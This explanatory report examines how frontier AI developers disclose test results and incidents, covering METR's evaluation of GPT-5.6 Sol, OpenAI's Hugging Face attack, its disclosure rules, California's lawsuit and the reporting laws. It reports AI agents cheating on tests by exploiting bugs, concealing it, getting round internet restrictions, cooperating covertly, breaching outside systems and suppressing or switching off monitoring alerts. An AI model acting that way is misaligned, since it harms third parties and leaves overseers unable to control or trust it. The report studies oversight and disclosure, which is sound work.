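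The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies 16 questions about their whistleblowing policies for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers. But a company can describe its policy accurately without knowing whether its staff would dare to use it.

AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, approved by Coventry University's ethics board, for employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how their employers assess reports. AIWI plans to publish the findings, though not to compare companies, and none appear to be public yet. Because participants volunteer, their answers may not represent all staff. To test the argument about research habits directly, a survey would also need to cover whether employees came from research or engineering, and what they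 did the last time they found a mistake in their own work.

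## How frontier developers report test results and incidents

Until someone publishes such a survey, the best evidence on how frontier developers report test results and incidents is their own disclosures. They publish test results mainly in system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. They disclose incidents in blog posts, technical reports and notices to governments, sometimes only after outsiders have made an incident public.

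A researcher with a new method wants a high score, but a company testing whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack has reason to prefer a low one, since a high score can delay a launch or require costly safeguards. The student in the earlier examples inflated her result by working harder on her own method than on the baseline. Testers can understate a model's dangerous capabilities by not trying hard enough to elicit them.

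### Tests that find no danger

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who lets it try once has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail. With 20 attempts, she has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, and with 100 she is almost certain to see one. Someone misusing the model can keep trying, so a system card that reports a failure should also give the number of attempts. Even 20 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

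*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than users will later have. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a harmful capability, and most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

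The Singapore document cites 2025 warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that tests of their own models had not ruled out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. The companies published these inconclusive results even though clear passes would have suited them better, so system cards do not simply reproduce the positive-results bias of conference papers. But readers can judge how worrying such a warning is only if the company also describes the tests.

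METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the written policies of 12 developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that seven of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, state an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. The policies of xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver and Magic do not. A company that states this intention still has to report, for each model, how many attempts it allowed and which tools it provided.

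The tests may also be poorly suited to measuring the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework in which the provider acknowledges that few public benchmarks directly target frontier risks, and that a standard coding test would need adapting before it could detect malicious code. Bean and colleagues found that papers that introduce language model benchmarks rarely report uncertainty.

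Outside evaluators could check a developer's tests, but they often have limited access, information and time, so they can miss a capability that the model has, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, from queries with minimal background information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. If system cards stated the level, readers could better judge how much weight to give an outside test.

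The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific about resources. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release, adequate computing, and documentation. Where security allows, evaluators may also need a version of the model with minimal safeguards and a record of its reasoning. These standards cover what evaluators receive, but readers of a system card benefit only if the developer publishes the evaluators' methods and findings.

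### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published a good example of uncertainty reporting when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. It exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the tasks, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

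| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to about five and a half years of full-time work. It is this wide because excluding the cheating left several of the long tasks with no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

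The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate covers only the variation that remains after someone decides how to score cheating, and that decision changed the estimate more than twentyfold. A system card could have reported the estimate with its interval and looked careful while omitting this uncertainty. Similarly, the student ran the same 30 questions ten times, so her error bars could not reflect the choice of questions.

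METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the company's own data. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave a more orderly result, METR reported an estimate of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

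METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR staff member Rif Saurous later told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

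METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment and had shared internal incidents. METR reasoned that a company that catches overt misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse, and said it might worry more if a future model appeared to misbehave much less. The argument resembles Edmondson's conclusion that a higher error count in a hospital unit could reflect staff who were more open about errors.

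The reassurance soon looked weaker, because OpenAI's agents had already been getting around restrictions on internet access for a month when METR published its post on 26 June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen signs of this in late May, but that their significance was not clear to the people who handled a related security incident in July. The company had evidently detected some misbehaviour without recognising a pattern.

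### A null result and a withdrawn recommendation

A randomised biology trial published in February 2026 reported a null result. Its 153 participants worked on laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models, and 5.2 per cent of those with help achieved the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is about four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

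Too few participants succeeded for the trial to show whether the models help. By the usual formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI help to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would almost double the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

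Publishing the result was still useful, because a trial that found a large effect would have attracted much more attention, and without this one readers would have had nothing to set against it. But the trial is weak evidence that AI safety has escaped positive-results bias, because a company that wants to release a model would welcome a finding of "no detectable help to novices", even though it would disappoint a researcher who wants a striking paper.

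OpenAI reported a mistake of its own in July 2026, when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. A company can do this with a post on its website, but conference authors seldom have a way to tell readers that they have changed their minds about a published result. People choosing a benchmark since then have had a warning, but the withdrawal did not add one to scores that developers had already published, so someone reading an old release document may not know about it.

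### When the 2026 incidents became public

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered or used other people's systems without permission, mostly during training or testing. The table lists the main cases in the order they happened, with the undated one last.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
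| OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | unclear | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents wrote to a German wiki | spring 2026 | unclear, but before outsiders reported it | 4 September | outside researchers |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | from April | unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google incident | May | unclear | September | a press report, which Google confirmed |
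| OpenAI agents and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | unclear | 10 September, when the government was told | unclear |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July | 20 July, with early signs in late May | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta incident | unclear | unclear | months afterwards | Meta |

The column for when the developer learned of the incident is the least complete, although it matters most for judging conduct. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. Readers also need the date OpenAI found out to tell whether it was slow to report the incident or slow to detect it. If OpenAI knew within a week, it kept quiet for 11 weeks. If it found the incident in early September while searching old records, it reported promptly but had been monitoring badly.

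The October 2025 case suggests that detection can be slow. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* included it in September 2026 among six reports on behaviour observed "in the last six months", but The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the event to October 2025. If both are accurate, OpenAI took more than four months to notice what the model had done.

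The number of rows in the table is a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI has the most, but it has also published the most detailed account of an incident and faced the closest investigation. A developer that watches its agents less closely would have fewer incidents to disclose. The number also depends on whether victims notice. Hugging Face detected an intrusion and announced it, but the owner of a neglected website might never check for one.

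### What OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 36 days after it acknowledged its role. It attributed the attack to several failings in how it had trained, tested and monitored the agents. Training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating, and they had learned to persist with tasks that seemed impossible. The cybersecurity test they were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack, 93 per cent came from those 198.

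The company's account of the weeks before the attack reveals more about its reporting culture. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating in ways they were not supposed to and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed the known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents had been cooperating, and within days the agents had found another way to cooperate.

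In Argyris and Schön's terms, the security team corrected an action without questioning the assumption behind it, that the agents were working separately inside a sealed environment. The May observation was a near miss that could have prompted someone to question that assumption. Westrum would have seen this as a problem of information flow, because one part of the company had news that another part needed.

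Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report on the same day. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own evidence of what happened on its systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

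California and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company learned of its loss of control. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of this only when Hugging Face told the company. According to OpenAI's August post, its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts the alarm came after the attack was over, but if OpenAI's own monitoring raised it, at least one of the company's safeguards worked.

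OpenAI says it has since better isolated its test environments, restricted their internet access and put much more computing into monitoring agents' reasoning. These changes to the system go further than the repair in early July, but they have not ended the problem. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The disclosure is evidence of good reporting but also of weak safeguards.

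### The wiki and the other cases

In the wiki case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found and reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history so others could check the evidence. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

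OpenAI officials had known about the activity and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company explained its decision by saying that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A journal might reject a paper for repeating earlier findings, but repetition is a reason to disclose a safety problem. If one airline crew misreads a clearance, the crew may be careless, but if three crews misread it, the clearance is probably at fault.

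Anthropic found and announced its own three breaches. It attributed them to misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, and said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of the evidence for the cause and the changes came from the company itself. For the Medicare, Google and Meta incidents, no independently checked explanation appears to be public, and it is hard to tell whether anything changed.

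Some other incidents came out only because third parties reported them. One example, listed by CNA, is an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, which OpenAI acknowledged after those reports. The Indian Express says that Moonshot AI, like Anthropic and Meta, reported incidents months after they occurred.

### OpenAI's rules for disclosing misbehaviour

The wiki episode led OpenAI to adopt written rules on 16 September. Under these rules, any employee can flag a case in which a model departed from its goals, instructions or safety constraints. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the targets are six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including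 those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, have no deadline.

Under these rules, OpenAI could disclose a minor oddity within two weeks but take as long as it thought necessary to disclose a case like the Medicare incident. The company could give a short notice early and the explanation later, as it did with Hugging Face, even though complex investigations take longer and a premature report can be wrong.

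The framework meets part of Reason's description of a reporting culture, because anyone can report and the process covers events that harmed nobody. Reports in NASA's aviation system go to an agency that cannot suspend licences and does not sell flights, whereas OpenAI's own employees decide whether to publish a case. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

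OpenAI also rightly warned that its first six reports were individual examples, not a complete list or evidence of how often models misbehave. Readers therefore can't use them to calculate a rate of misbehavior. They face a similar problem when a paper reports results from three seeds but not the total number of runs.

### Eighty incidents and 27 disclosures

California's lawsuit suggests how many incidents may go unpublished. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, or about a third.

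The comparison resembles the one between journal articles on antidepressants and the regulator's files, in which the same drug companies gave a fuller account to an authority that could demand it. It is much less reliable than the drug study, which compared complete records trial by trial. The figure of 80 comes from one side in a lawsuit, and the public does not know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. An agent that briefly reached a blocked web page and one that entered a hospital's database might each count as one incident.

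The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knows of and supplied mainly blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this would be the strongest evidence yet of a poor reporting culture at a frontier developer, but no court has tested it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

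That reply is partly persuasive about the numbers. A rival that had 30 incidents and disclosed 27 of them would have the same public count as OpenAI. Nobody has published a figure comparable to OpenAI's 80 for Anthropic, Google or Meta, and the 80 includes only the incidents that OpenAI noticed.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It places stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with such legislation. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice accept its reporting rules. The table is based on Kodama and Chen's summary of the rules.

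| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | in force | from 1 January 2027 | signatories since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| What developers report | deaths or injuries from loss of control, catastrophic harm, certain thefts of a model, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls | broadly similar | serious disruption of infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
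| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, in the order of the harms above |

In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to file one. It can be fined up to the same amount for breaking a promise in its published safety framework, such as a promise to test its models thoroughly.

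The EU code requires a signatory's incident report to include an analysis of the root cause and the corrective measures the signatory has taken or recommends. The final version is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports resemble the postmortems that software engineers write, but they go to a regulator.

California's short list of reportable incidents does not clearly include a model breaking into another company's computers without injuring anyone. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The item on deceptive models comes closest, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. The law was written mainly for catastrophes, so it does not cover many of the near misses that Reason's model depends on.

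California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start for a company that monitors its agents poorly. A shorter deadline would not have made OpenAI acknowledge the Hugging Face attack much sooner, since it did so one day after making the connection. The more important delay was between late May and 19 July, when staff had evidence of the underlying problem but did not understand it.

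### Protection for staff who report

SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel and update them every month on the investigation. O'Leary and Chappell's list for aviation included both confidentiality and feedback.

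Other employees in California have only the state's general protection for people who report a suspected breach of the law. Suppose a software engineer with no role in risk management notices agents leaving messages for one another. This is important, but it may break no law and may be far from a catastrophe. If her manager punishes her for reporting it, neither protection clearly covers her. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

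Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks from their models, and to remind staff of this policy every year. The code also asks signatories to allow open challenges to decisions about risk. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also entitled employees whose contracts fall under EU law to enforceable protection.

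In aviation, a pilot who reports her own inadvertent mistake can avoid a fine. None of these AI laws works quite the same way. They mainly protect employees who report their employer, and do little for an engineer who has to admit that she misconfigured a test. Whether she speaks up still depends on how her manager treats honest errors.

### Enforcement so far

No developer's incident report or fine under SB 53 or the EU code appears to be public, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether developers are reporting properly. The system might be working well in private, or the Office of Emergency Services might have received very few reports.

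Public enforcement has relied on older laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. At the end of that month, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena, a formal demand for information. At about the same time, reports surfaced that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of several developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

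The state sued on 16 November under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, any profits from the alleged conduct, and a court order to stop it. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change OpenAI's practices could cost the company far more.

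Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals from an expert panel. They include a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, a wider range of reportable incidents, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to developers, so that companies would no longer choose their own. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, before an auditor would have had a release to examine.

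These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that the existing law can succeed only if enough information about serious incidents reaches the state, because the law lets developers design their own safety practices and relies on government to verify their claims. Widening the list of reportable incidents would probably help more than shortening the deadline, because the state could then also learn about near misses.

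A wider duty to report would also make the public record harder to interpret at first. If California received 20 reports in one year and 200 in the next, agents might have become more dangerous, or companies might have begun to report incidents they used to keep to themselves. To tell the two apart, regulators could use the same method as the hospital in the earlier example. They would audit a random sample of each developer's logs and check how many of the incidents they found had been reported.
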